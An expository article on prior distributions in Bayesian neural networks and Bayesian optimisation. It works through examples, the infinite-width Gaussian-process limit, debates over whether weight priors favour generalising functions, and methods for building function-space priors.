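# Prior beliefs in Bayesian neural networks and Bayesian optimisation, and what they make inspectable

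## What does it mean to give a neural network a prior belief?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, have a probability distribution instead of single values. Whoever builds the network chooses a distribution over the weights, called the prior, before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to give a second distribution, the posterior. Bayesian optimisation uses the same rule to predict how well a system will perform under untried settings when each test takes a lot of time or money. Machine-learning engineers use it to choose the settings for training neural networks, where a single trial can mean training a whole network.

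Giving a neural network a prior belief means deciding, before training, how probable each possible setting of its weights is. In this literature, "belief" is a statistical term for the probability distribution someone chose, and it does not imply that the network holds an opinion in the everyday sense.

### Weights, training and hyperparameters

A neural network is a function f(x, w), where x is the input (such as the pixels of an image), w is the list of all the weights, and the value of f is the prediction. In the usual construction, described in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023), each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Changing w changes the function, so a single design represents a family of functions. Modern designs have millions or billions of weights.

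Ordinary training searches this family for one good member. An engineer picks a loss, which measures how far the predictions fall from the known answers, and an algorithm moves the weights step by step in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of each step. Like the number of layers, it is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone fixes before training starts. To compare two hyperparameter settings, an engineer usually trains a network with each and measures the error on a validation set, which is data held back from training.

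Neal observed in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, a conference paper from the early 1990s, that searching for a single best w often leads to overfitting, where the network models the noise in its training data along with the real pattern. A common remedy is weight decay, which adds a penalty λ|w|² to the loss. Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is another hyperparameter. This penalty amounts to a preference for small weights. The Bayesian approach expresses such a preference as a probability distribution and keeps every setting of the weights that remains plausible given the data, whereas ordinary training keeps only one.

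### Bayes' rule for weights

Let D stand for the training data, a list of inputs with their observed outputs. Bayes' rule for the weights is

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

- p(w) is the prior: the probability of the weights w before the data.
- p(D | w) is the likelihood: how probable the observed outputs would be if w were the true weights.
- p(D) is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood: the average of p(D | w) over all weights, each counted by its prior probability. It does not depend on w, and it makes the result add up to one.
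- p(w | D) is the posterior: the probability of w once the data are in.

In Neal's setting, each weight has a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior centred on zero, and the likelihood models each observed output as the network's output plus Gaussian noise.

A posterior over weights is not yet a prediction. For a new input x\* with unknown output y\*, the posterior predictive distribution is

p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, w) p(w | D) dw

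The term p(y\* | x\*, w) is the prediction that one setting of the weights gives. The integral averages these predictions over all settings, and each setting counts in proportion to its posterior probability. For a real network, the integral runs over every weight at once and has no closed-form solution, so people approximate it.

The averaging matters for classifiers too. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that a classifier's output should come from this average and proposed a simple approximation to it. The approximation made the outputs of the single most probable network less extreme, and performance improved.

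### One weight, worked in full

A model with a single weight can be worked through in a few lines of algebra. Suppose y = wx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the prior is w ~ N(0, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. We then observe one data point, y = 2 at x = 1.

As a function of w, the prior is proportional to exp(−w²/2) and the likelihood to exp(−(2 − w)²/2). Multiplying them adds the exponents, and

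−(w² + (2 − w)²)/2 = −(w − 1)² − 1

The constant −1 drops out when we scale the result to add up to one. The remaining factor, exp(−(w − 1)²), has the shape of a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1/2, so the posterior is N(1, 1/2). The data alone would give w = 2, and the prior alone would give w = 0. Both variances are 1, so the data and the prior carry equal weight and the posterior mean is halfway between them.

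At x = 3, the output is 3w plus fresh noise, so its mean is 3 × 1 = 3. The uncertain weight contributes 3² × 1/2 = 4.5 to its variance and the noise contributes 1, for a total of 5.5.

Ordinary least squares would have given w = 2 and a prediction of 6. Weight decay with λ = 1/2, added to a loss of half the squared error, gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3. This matches the Bayesian mean, because here the penalty shrinks the weight by as much as the prior does. But treating w = 1 as certain gives a predictive variance of 1, which is the noise alone, and omits the 4.5 that comes from uncertainty about w.

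The choice of prior moves everything:

| Prior on w | Posterior on w | Prediction at x = 3 | Evidence p(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1/4) | N(0.4, 0.2) | mean 1.2, variance 2.8 | 0.072 |
| N(0, 1) | N(1, 0.5) | mean 3, variance 5.5 | 0.104 |
| N(0, 100) | N(1.98, 0.99) | mean 5.94, variance 9.91 | 0.039 |

A tighter prior pulls the prediction towards zero and narrows it, whether or not that prior is right. If the true slope is 2, outputs at x = 3 centre on 6, which is 1.3 standard deviations from the prediction under the N(0, 1) prior and 2.9 under the tight one. The posterior variance does not reveal this mismatch, because in this model it does not depend on y. An observation of y = 20, though extremely improbable under the prior, would have produced N(10, 1/2), with the same spread.

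The evidence does react to such a clash. It is low for the tight prior, which makes y = 2 improbable, and lower still for the very loose one, which spreads its probability over outcomes far from 2. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, built a method for comparing network designs and weight-decay settings on this quantity, and argued that it penalises over-flexible models automatically and helps to detect poor assumptions. (One data point is of course very little to choose a prior on.)

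### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

The predictive variance of 5.5 has two parts. The first, 4.5, comes from not knowing w. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. With a hundred observations at x = 1 instead of one, the posterior variance of w falls to 1/101, and the epistemic part of the predictive variance at x = 3 falls to about 0.09. The second part, 1, comes from noise in the observations. This is aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty, and it stays at 1 regardless of how much data is collected.

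Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often predictions are right. If a method produces many 95% intervals, about 95% of them should contain the outcome. *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024), which argues for Bayesian deep learning, illustrates overconfidence with chat assistants that, in January 2024, confidently gave wrong answers about a standard text code for sulphuric acid. This example doesn't establish how well calibrated the assistants were, because calibration is a property of a long run of predictions and has to be measured over many questions.

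Arbel and colleagues credit the Bayesian approach with well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, but calibration is guaranteed only when the assumptions hold. Suppose the true slopes in a long series of one-weight problems follow N(0, 1), and each problem has one observation at x = 1 and one prediction at x = 3. An analyst who uses the N(0, 1) prior gets 95% intervals that contain the outcome 95% of the time. An analyst who applies Bayes' rule just as correctly to the tighter prior N(0, 1/4) gets 95% intervals that contain it only about 78% of the time.

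### Gaussian processes and kernels

A prior can also sit directly on functions, with no weights in between. The standard tool for this is the Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Two ingredients specify it: a mean function, which gives the expected value at each input, and a kernel K(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs x and x′. In other words, the kernel fixes how strongly a measurement in one place bears on the value in another. A common choice, which Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, uses as his running example, is

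K(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/2)

Under this kernel, the correlation between two values is 0.61 when their inputs are 1 apart, 0.14 when they are 2 apart and 0.01 when they are 3 apart. Using it means assuming that the function is smooth, with nearby values similar and distant ones practically independent. Suppose the mean function is zero and an exact measurement gives f(0) = 2. The expected value at x = 1 then rises from 0 to 1.21, and the variance there falls from 1 to 0.63. Both barely change at x = 3.

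The one-weight model is also a Gaussian process. If w ~ N(0, 1), the outputs wx and wx′ have covariance xx′, so the kernel is K(x, x′) = xx′. This kernel expresses a much stronger assumption, that every function is a straight line through the origin, so one measurement at x = 1 shifts the prediction at x = 300.

Gaussian processes are used in Bayesian optimisation and also arise from Bayesian neural networks. In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal showed that some priors over weights become Gaussian processes as the network grows without limit. Garnett calls Gaussian processes the overwhelming favourite for modelling the unknown objective in Bayesian optimisation. One practical reason is that when measurements are exact or have Gaussian noise, the posterior is also a Gaussian process, given by an exact formula.

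### Where the two methods came from

Bayesian methods for neural networks took shape in the early 1990s. Buntine and Weigend published "Bayesian back-propagation" in 1991, and MacKay followed in 1992 with a framework for putting error bars on a network's weights and outputs. All three approximated the posterior with a Gaussian. Neal sampled from the posterior instead, and argued in a 1996 book that Bayesian methods let people use complex networks on limited data without worrying about overfitting.

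Bayesian optimisation is older than Bayesian neural networks, and Garnett traces it to a 1962 paper by Harold Kushner. Močkus (1975) developed the Bayesian approach in *On bayesian methods for seeking the extremum*, a paper for a July 1974 conference in Novosibirsk. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, brought it to engineering problems such as car-crash simulations, where one run might take twenty hours. They put unusual emphasis on validating the statistical model before using it to guide the search. In 2012, Snoek and colleagues connected the two fields by showing that Bayesian optimisation could tune the hyperparameters of machine-learning systems. Garnett attributes much of the revival of Bayesian optimisation to that paper and the high cost of training deep networks.

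### Three senses of "inspectable"

People who hope that Bayesian methods will make neural networks easier to inspect may want to inspect a model's assumptions, its behaviour, or the mechanism in between. A test problem that Neal took from MacKay illustrates all three. The task is to learn the position of the tip of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles, x₁ and x₂. One of the tip's two coordinates is 2.0 cos(x₁) + 1.3 cos(x₁ + x₂). Neal gave 200 noisy examples to a network with 16 hidden units and 82 weights, counting the constant terms.

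The prior is a stated assumption, so anyone can dispute it or rerun the analysis with a different one. Neal put Gaussian priors on the weights, with a separate scale for each of three groups of weights, and a vague prior on the size of the noise. It is harder to judge whether such a prior is reasonable, because a prior over weights has, in the words of Neal's thesis, "no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". For example, few people have a view on how large a hidden unit's weights should be in a model of a robot arm.

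A person can check a network's predictions without looking inside it. Neal drew 250 networks from an approximate posterior and averaged their outputs. The squared error on 200 fresh cases was 0.00559, slightly better than anything he got from conventional training. Noise alone accounts for about 0.005 of that error, so little further improvement was possible. He also plotted how much the sampled networks' outputs differed, and they differed more for inputs outside the region that the training data covered, as they should. This is one small artificial problem, but the same type of check can be applied to networks of any size.

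To make the network's internal mechanism readable, we would also need to know, for example, which hidden units compute the term 1.3 cos(x₁ + x₂) and how the later weights combine it with the rest. Sampling from the posterior does not tell us this. It yields 250 lists of 82 numbers, and Chang (2021) notes in *Bayesian Neural Networks* that the weights of such networks have no intuitive interpretation. The one-weight model is misleading in this respect, since a distribution over its weight w is easy to understand because w is the slope of a line.

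Claims about Bayesian methods and interpretability often leave unclear whether they concern a model's assumptions or its mechanism. Arbel and colleagues write that the Bayesian paradigm allows an elegant treatment of interpretability. Their first reason, that choosing a prior helps an analyst think through the task and its noise, is about assumptions. Papamarkou and colleagues go further, writing that a posterior gives a probabilistic interpretation of a network's parameters. That sounds like a claim about mechanism, but they also acknowledge that getting interpretable Bayesian inferences from deep networks still requires research.

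## What belief does a prior over weights express?

The usual prior for a Bayesian neural network gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with the same variance τ². Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, notes that recent models have often used vague defaults like this one, although the prior is among the most critical choices in a Bayesian analysis. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) still lists the design of a suitable prior among the complications of the approach.

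A simple prior over weights makes some functions far more probable than others, even though hardly anyone holds a belief about a single weight. For very wide networks, we can use algebra to work out which functions are more probable. For other networks, we can sample weights from the prior and inspect the functions they produce.

### Weight decay as a prior

Suppose the network has d weights, each with the prior N(0, τ²). Multiplying the d densities and taking the negative logarithm gives

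−log p(w) = |w|²/(2τ²) + (d/2) log(2πτ²)

Only the first term depends on w, so Bayes' rule becomes

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) + |w|²/(2τ²) + constant

The term −log p(D | w) is the ordinary training loss. It equals half the squared error, up to a constant, when the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and it equals the usual cross-entropy loss for a classifier. The most probable weights under the posterior therefore minimise the loss plus weight decay, with λ = 1/(2τ²). Setting τ² = 1 gives the λ = 1/2 of the one-weight example. Many programs average the loss over the n training examples instead of summing it, and then λ = 1/(2nτ²).

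The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the belief a training recipe implies. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures in the ordinary way, with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.002. Solving for τ² gives 0.005, so under this prior a typical weight lies about 0.07 from zero. For the Bayesian version of the same network they used τ² = 1, a variance 200 times larger. That choice followed earlier papers, while the smaller variance came from a recipe tuned for accuracy.

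Training with weight decay keeps one setting of the weights and discards the rest of the posterior. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that this loses a lot in modern networks, because many settings fit the data about equally well. He cites experiments that found valleys of low loss in which the networks made different predictions on test data. Their disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, and he attributes the overconfidence of ordinary classifiers to leaving it out. A flat prior, which prefers no setting to any other, has no effect on which weights are most probable, but it can have a large effect on the average over all settings.

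The most probable weights under a belief can also be quite untypical of it. If every weight in the 82-weight robot-arm network has the prior N(0, 1), the single most probable setting is w = 0, which makes the network output zero for every input. Yet draws from this prior have a length |w| of about 9, and fewer than one in 500 has a length below 7, because there is much more volume far from zero than near it. With a million weights, nearly every draw has a length within a few units of 1,000. A contributor to the forum thread *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* pictures the posterior of a large network under such a prior as "a shell made of finely veined marble".

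### One hidden layer, made infinitely wide

What matters about a prior over weights, as Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, put it, is the prior over functions that it implies. He found this prior for networks with one hidden layer by letting the number of hidden units, H, grow without limit. Leaving out the constant term at the output, such a network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x), with hⱼ(x) = φ(aⱼ + uⱼ·x)

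Hidden unit j has incoming weights uⱼ, a constant aⱼ and an output weight vⱼ, and φ is the fixed nonlinear function. Every unit's incoming weights have the same prior, every vⱼ has the prior N(0, σ²/H), and all units are independent. The derivation has five steps.

1. Since vⱼ has mean zero and is independent of hⱼ(x), the term vⱼhⱼ(x) has mean zero and variance (σ²/H) E[h(x)²]. The expectation E runs over the prior on one unit's incoming weights.
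2. There are H independent terms, so their variances add up to σ² E[h(x)²]. The H cancels. Had we given each vⱼ a fixed variance, the output would have grown without bound as we added units.
3. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, independent, identically distributed terms with finite variance tends to a Gaussian. So f(x) tends to N(0, σ² E[h(x)²]).
4. For two inputs, the product f(x)f(x′) contains terms of the form vⱼvₖhⱼ(x)hₖ(x′). Those with j ≠ k average to zero, and the others add up to K(x, x′) = σ² E[h(x)h(x′)].
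5. The same theorem holds for several inputs at once. The values of f at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so f is a Gaussian process with kernel K.

Neal's argument proves that the kernel exists without giving a formula for it. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, calculated it for certain activation functions and weight priors, which let him make predictions with an infinite network by ordinary matrix algebra. A formula is also known for the popular activation φ(z) = max(0, z), called ReLU. With σ² = 2, no constants and incoming weights drawn from N(0, 1),

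K(x, x′) = |x||x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The outputs for two inputs 60° apart have a correlation of 0.61. At 90° the correlation is 0.32, and for opposite inputs it is zero. This is a belief that a person can read and dispute: the network's outputs are similar for inputs that point in similar directions.

Other choices of φ and of the prior for the incoming weights express other beliefs. Neal found that, depending on these choices, the functions could be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion (the path of a randomly jostled particle). Step 3 also depends on the output weights having finite variance. If their distribution has tails so heavy that the variance is infinite, a few units can dominate the sum, and the limit is no longer a Gaussian process.

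All this concerns the network before it has seen any data. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) gives the previously missing proof that the posterior over functions also converges to the Gaussian process posterior, including for deep networks. Real networks have finite width, and their priors over functions are not Gaussian. *Exact marginal prior distributions* (2021) derives the exact prior on the output for a single input in some fully connected networks. With ReLU units, this prior is a mixture with one component for each possible number of active units in each layer.

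### Why the infinite network learns no features

Training a finite network changes the incoming weights so that the hidden units respond to features that help with the task. This feature learning disappears in Neal's limit. In the infinite network, the similarity of two inputs at the hidden layer is the average of hⱼ(x)hⱼ(x′) over infinitely many units, which equals its prior expectation by the law of large numbers, regardless of the data. Each unit contributes only about 1/√H of the output, so fitting the data requires almost no change in any one unit's incoming weights, and their posterior stays at the prior.

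Suppose the right answer depends only on the first of 100 input numbers. A finite network can enlarge its weights on that number and shrink the others, but the infinite ReLU network keeps comparing inputs by their angle across all 100. For this reason, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) warn in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* against treating the infinite limit as a replacement for real networks. The limit's kernel is easy to interpret but fixed, whereas training a finite network is in many ways like learning a kernel.

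The limit assumes that the width is far larger than the depth and the number of training examples. Hanin and Jiang (2026), *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, instead let the number of layers L, the width N and the number of training examples P grow together. They find that r = LP/N acts as an effective depth. As r goes to zero, their result reduces to the fixed-kernel case. For small positive r, the posterior predictive still matches that of a kernel method, but the kernel depends on the training data.

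In the noise-free case, to first order in r, the data leave the mean prediction unchanged and multiply its variance by 1 + (ν − 1)r. The number ν measures how large the training outputs are relative to their expected size under the prior, and it is close to 1 when they look like draws from the prior. With r = 0.1 and ν = 3, the variance rises by 20%. The posterior variance therefore depends on the observed outputs, which it did not in the one-weight model.

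Hanin and Jiang also find that in linear networks, a larger r always raises the evidence, the quantity MacKay used to compare network designs. With a nonlinear activation, the effect depends on the labels. For ReLU-type units and nearly orthogonal inputs of standard length, their formula implies that extra depth lowers the evidence when half the labels are +1 and half are −1, and raises it when all the labels are the same.

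These results describe how feature learning begins in fully connected networks whose activations are close to linear in each layer. They also assume fewer training examples than input dimensions. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 units and 50,000 training examples has r = 500, which is far too large for a first-order formula to apply.

### Drawing functions from the prior

An analyst can see what a realistic network's prior implies by running a prior predictive check, which needs no formula. The analyst draws a complete set of weights from the prior, runs the untrained network on real inputs and looks at the outputs. Each draw gives one function. The analyst then asks whether functions like these seemed plausible before anyone had seen a label.

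Wenzel and colleagues drew weights from N(0, 1) for a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network. For each draw, they averaged the network's class probabilities over all the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes such as frogs and trucks. A sensible classifier would average about 10% for each class, but each draw put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. Averaged over 100 draws, the class probabilities were nearly uniform.

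A prior can give uniform predictions on average and still express a strong belief about how the photographs are labelled. In an extreme case, each function drawn from the prior assigns every photograph to the same class, and that class is equally likely to be any of the ten. For any one photograph, this prior gives each class a probability of 10%. But after a single photograph labelled "frog", the posterior gives probability 1 to the other 49,999 being frogs too. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that N(0, 1) is a poor prior for this network. They got similar results with He scaling, a common recipe that gives smaller weights to units with more inputs.

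Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the effect with a prior variance of 10 and attributed it to the prior's scale. Large weights produce large outputs, which saturate the function that turns outputs into class probabilities, so one class gets nearly all the probability. With a standard deviation of 0.24, which they derived from a standard weight-decay setting, individual draws from the prior spread probability reasonably across the classes. They also found that the effect of even the badly scaled prior shrank quickly as they added training images.

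But scale can't be the whole explanation. He scaling gives most of a ResNet-20's weights a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 to 0.12, below Wilson and Izmailov's 0.24, and Wenzel and colleagues still saw predictions concentrated on a few classes. The two groups used different variants of the network, which may account for some of the discrepancy. Wenzel and colleagues had examined the prior because the exact posterior predicted poorly, and none of the prior variances they tried fixed that.

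A prior over weights can also imply a belief about the labels. Adlam, Snoek and Smith argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) that common priors greatly overestimate how noisy the labels are in benchmarks like CIFAR-10, where people have labelled the images carefully.

### Priors modelled on trained weights

People who have no beliefs about weights might form some by examining trained networks. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained several networks without a weight penalty, so that no existing prior would shape the result, and then examined the weights.

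In a fully connected network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with many close to zero and a few very large. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a 3 × 3 filter tended to have similar values. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 had these correlations in every layer, and they were stronger in later layers. The weights in its early layers were also heavy-tailed, while those in its later layers were close to Gaussian.

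Fortuin and colleagues turned these patterns into priors. They used the Laplace and Student-t distributions for the heavy tails. For the filters, they used a Gaussian in which the correlation between two weights is exp(−d), where d is their distance in pixels. Adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.37, and weights at opposite corners have a correlation of 0.06. The Gaussian prior expresses the belief that useful filters are smooth.

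With heavy-tailed priors, the fully connected networks had considerably lower error on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under the standard posterior. Their calibration got worse on MNIST's handwritten digits but better on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing. The correlated prior also improved the convolutional networks, but only slightly unless the researchers artificially sharpened the posterior. On a set of regression problems, no prior was better overall, although the sampler had not fully explored those posteriors.

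The small convolutional network had heavy-tailed weights after training, as the fully connected one did, but heavy-tailed priors generally made its predictions worse than Gaussian priors did. So matching the distribution of individual trained weights does not guarantee a good prior over functions. Taking a prior from networks trained on the same data is also somewhat circular. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge that such methods risk overfitting, but say they borrowed only the general shape of the distributions and did not fit the numbers. They expect the best prior to depend heavily on the task and the architecture.

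### Does the prior favour functions that generalise?

A more basic objection began with a claim on Twitter by the researcher Carles Gelada that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Wilson wrote a thorough response. About a month after the claim, Gelada and Buckman, in the blog post *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, justified the original argument more fully. Suppose f is the correct function for a classification task, and g agrees with f on every training example but gives wrong answers elsewhere. Networks can represent functions like g, since earlier experiments had trained them to fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. Both functions give the training data D probability 1, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged:

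p(f | D) / p(g | D) = p(f) / p(g)

Suppose two functions fit the training data equally well, but only one generalises to new data. If the prior gives them similar probability, so does the posterior, no matter how much training data there is. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior "generalization-agnostic". An extreme example is a prior that gives equal probability to every possible way of sorting 50,000 photographs into ten classes. After 49,999 labels, the posterior still gives each class a 10% probability for the last photograph.

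Wilson accepts that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous, because it would amount to white noise. The dispute is over whether a Gaussian prior over weights produces a similar prior over functions. Gelada and Buckman suspected that it does. They reasoned that a Gaussian gives similar density to nearby points, and that training moves the weights only slightly from their random start whether the labels are right or wrong, so good and bad weights should have similar prior density. On this view, Bayesian networks might work in practice only because their approximations miss the true posterior. They labelled this part of the argument speculation.

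A function's prior probability is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it, not the density at any one of them. At equal density, a function that occupies a thousand times more of the weight space is a thousand times more probable. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* describes later work suggesting that simple functions take up most of the space, though the post says the results do not decisively prove this.

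Wilson replied that the architecture supplies the preference. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so even a vague prior over its weights gives a structured distribution over functions. He and Izmailov then tested this by drawing weights for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, from the prior and comparing the untrained network's outputs on pairs of MNIST digits. At every prior variance they tried, the outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. This is only mild support, because two images of the same digit also have similar pixels, so a cruder model might show the same pattern.

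Wilson and Izmailov trained a Gaussian process on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. It fitted the training labels perfectly but classified new images at chance level. Trained on the true labels, the same model classified 54.3% of new images correctly. A model's ability to fit random labels therefore does not mean that its prior gives them the same probability as true labels. They also estimated the model evidence as they corrupted more of the labels, and it fell steadily for both the Gaussian process and a Bayesian ResNet-20. If the priors had given right and wrong labels equal probability, the evidence would not have fallen.

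The estimates are approximate, but they are evidence against the claim that standard priors do not favour functions that generalise. They do not show whether this preference is strong enough to give trustworthy uncertainties, which Gelada and Buckman asked Bayesians to demonstrate. The preference also comes largely from the architecture and does not appear in the formula N(0, τ²). Wilson and Izmailov themselves acknowledge that the resulting distribution over functions may be hard to interpret.

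## How can knowledge about the task be put into the prior?

An engineer who models a composite material may know that it gets stiffer as the share of fibre rises, and that the change is gradual. Neither fact is about any particular weight in a neural network. Nisonoff, Wang and Listgarten (2022), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with Priors on Function Values*, distinguish knowledge of the values a function takes from knowledge of how smoothly it varies. A Gaussian process encodes the first in its mean function and the second in its kernel. A prior over weights entangles the two, and there is generally no way to convert a belief about values into a distribution over weights.

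Default priors also encode unintended beliefs about smoothness. In *Towards Expressive Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Coker, Pradier and Doshi-Velez (2019) consider a small network with one input, in which each hidden unit responds most strongly around one value, its centre. A unit with incoming weight w and constant b is centred at −b/w. If w and b both have the prior N(0, 1), half of all centres lie between −1 and 1, and only one in eight is more than 5 from zero. Functions drawn from this prior therefore vary near zero and flatten out far from it, even when the input's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in °C.

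Coker and colleagues instead put a prior on how densely the centres fill the input range. Denser centres make the function vary faster, and the design narrows each unit's response to match, so the typical size of the outputs stays the same. The analyst can then set the speed of variation and the output size separately, as with a kernel. This design covers only one special kind of network with a single hidden layer. For other networks, the knowledge can come from a prior over functions, weights trained on an earlier task, a collection of related datasets, or a program that simulates data.

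### Translating a prior over functions into weights

A function-space prior is a prior stated over the functions a network can compute. Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024), in *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, show how to turn one into a prior over weights. They work in civil engineering, where a cheap approximate model of a material often exists before any expensive data. Three of their test priors, A, B and C, are Gaussian processes on inputs between −1 and 1. All three have the mean function 2x, so the expected output rises with the input, and the kernel

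K(x, x′) = 0.6 exp(−(x − x′)²/(2L²))

The priors differ only in the lengthscale L, the distance over which function values stay strongly correlated. The formula gives the middle two columns of the table below. The last column is the average variance of the weights in networks that Ghorbanian and colleagues fitted to functions from each prior.

| Prior | L | Correlation of deviations from the mean, inputs 0.2 apart | Chance that the function falls over a step of 0.1 | Variance of fitted weights |
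|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.97 | 2% | 0.0018 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.61 | 30% | 0.0087 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 42% | 0.067 |

None of these priors guarantees that the output always rises. Prior A comes close, while a function drawn from prior C falls almost as often as it rises. An expert can see this from the formula or a plot of a few draws, and object before anyone trains a network.

The translation into weights has four steps:

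1. Draw 100 functions from the Gaussian process.
2. Train one network to reproduce each function. All 100 networks start from almost the same weights, so that the differences between them come from the functions and not from the starting points.
3. Compute the mean and the covariance of the 100 resulting lists of weights.
4. Use the Gaussian with that mean and covariance as the prior over weights.

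Ghorbanian and colleagues then tested which features of this distribution matter by sampling weights from simpler versions of it and plotting the resulting functions. A Gaussian centred on zero lost the rising trend. Using the right mean and a separate variance for each layer restored the trend, even without correlations between weights. But this version failed on a fourth prior, D, whose uncertainty varies across the input range, and heavier tails did not help. Only the version with correlations recovered the mean and uncertainty of all four priors, though imperfectly. The fitted weights did have heavy tails, as Fortuin and colleagues had found in networks trained on images, but in this experiment the tails mattered less than the correlations.

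Each network had 7,801 weights, so a full covariance matrix has about 30 million distinct entries. An estimate from 100 networks can describe variation in at most 99 directions, which keeps the amount of computation small.

To combine the prior with data, Ghorbanian and colleagues train an ensemble. In an ordinary deep ensemble, several networks start from different random weights, train separately and have their predictions averaged. In their anchored version, network k also pays a penalty for moving away from its own draw from the prior, wₖ:

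loss = (squared error, scaled by the noise) + (w − wₖ)ᵀ Σ⁺ (w − wₖ)

Here Σ⁺ is a generalised inverse of the covariance from step 3. The penalty for moving the weights is large in directions where the prior networks varied little and small where they varied a lot. In the thousands of directions where the 100 networks didn't vary, however, the penalty is zero and the weights can move freely. This departs from the stated prior, since a Gaussian with that covariance would forbid movement in those directions.

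In the main test, networks predicted five properties of a fibre composite from four inputs. They trained on 50 simulated samples drawn from a different distribution than the test samples. The anchored ensemble had a root-mean-square error of 0.16, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary ensemble. Its miscalibration area, which is zero when stated confidence matches the results exactly, was 0.09, compared with 0.17. Accuracy improved most (by 66%) for the property that the prior's mean function already predicted well. The comparison slightly overstates the prior's benefit, because the researchers fitted the slope of that mean function to the same training data.

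An analyst who uses this method can inspect the Gaussian process and also draw functions from the weight prior to see how much was lost in translating the process into that prior. The covariance matrix is no more readable than the weights.

### Comparing distributions over functions directly

Functional variational inference avoids the translation. Variational inference chooses, from a family of manageable distributions, the one that does best on some objective. (The next section explains it in more detail.) In 2019, Sun and colleagues applied it to networks with an objective stated over functions:

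(average log-likelihood of the data under q) − KL(q, p)

Here q is the distribution over functions that the network's uncertain weights produce, and p is the function-space prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q, p) is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when q and p are identical, and it grows as q puts more probability where p has little.

For whole functions, this divergence can be infinite. This happens when p is the Gaussian process with kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/2) and q is the one-weight model's distribution over the lines wx. At the inputs 1 and 2, the model's outputs are w and 2w, so all its output pairs lie on one line in the plane of possible pairs. The Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives any single line probability zero, so q puts all its probability where p has none. A network with d weights has the same problem at more than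 d inputs, because its outputs there lie on a surface of at most d dimensions, which the Gaussian process also gives probability zero.

Adding a little noise to both distributions makes the divergence finite, but the amount of noise then determines its value. For the two inputs above and w ~ N(0, 1), the divergence is 2.3 with a noise variance of 0.01, 4.6 with 0.0001 and 6.9 with 0.000001. Practical methods compare q and p only at a finite set of inputs, and the choice of inputs is also arbitrary. Ghorbanian and colleagues point out that this choice affects how much the prior counts relative to the data, and Coker and colleagues note that such methods guarantee nothing outside the region the inputs cover.

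Tran and colleagues (2020) later fitted a weight prior to a Gaussian process by minimising a different measure, the Wasserstein distance, according to *Incorporating functional summary information in Bayesian neural networks using a Dirichlet process* (Raj, Cui and colleagues, 2023). This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it stays finite even when the two do not overlap. In the example with two inputs, one standard version of the distance is 1.24 without any noise. Any ordinary inference method can use the fitted prior.

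FSP-Laplace (Cinquin et al., 2024) first searches for a single good function and then builds a Gaussian approximation around it. The search uses the penalty ½ fᵀK⁻¹f, where f lists the network's outputs at chosen inputs and K holds the kernel's values for each pair of those inputs. With the kernel above and two inputs a distance of 1 apart, the penalty is 0.62 for the outputs (1, 1) and 2.54 for the outputs (1, −1). An expert can check from these numbers how strongly the penalty discourages abrupt changes.

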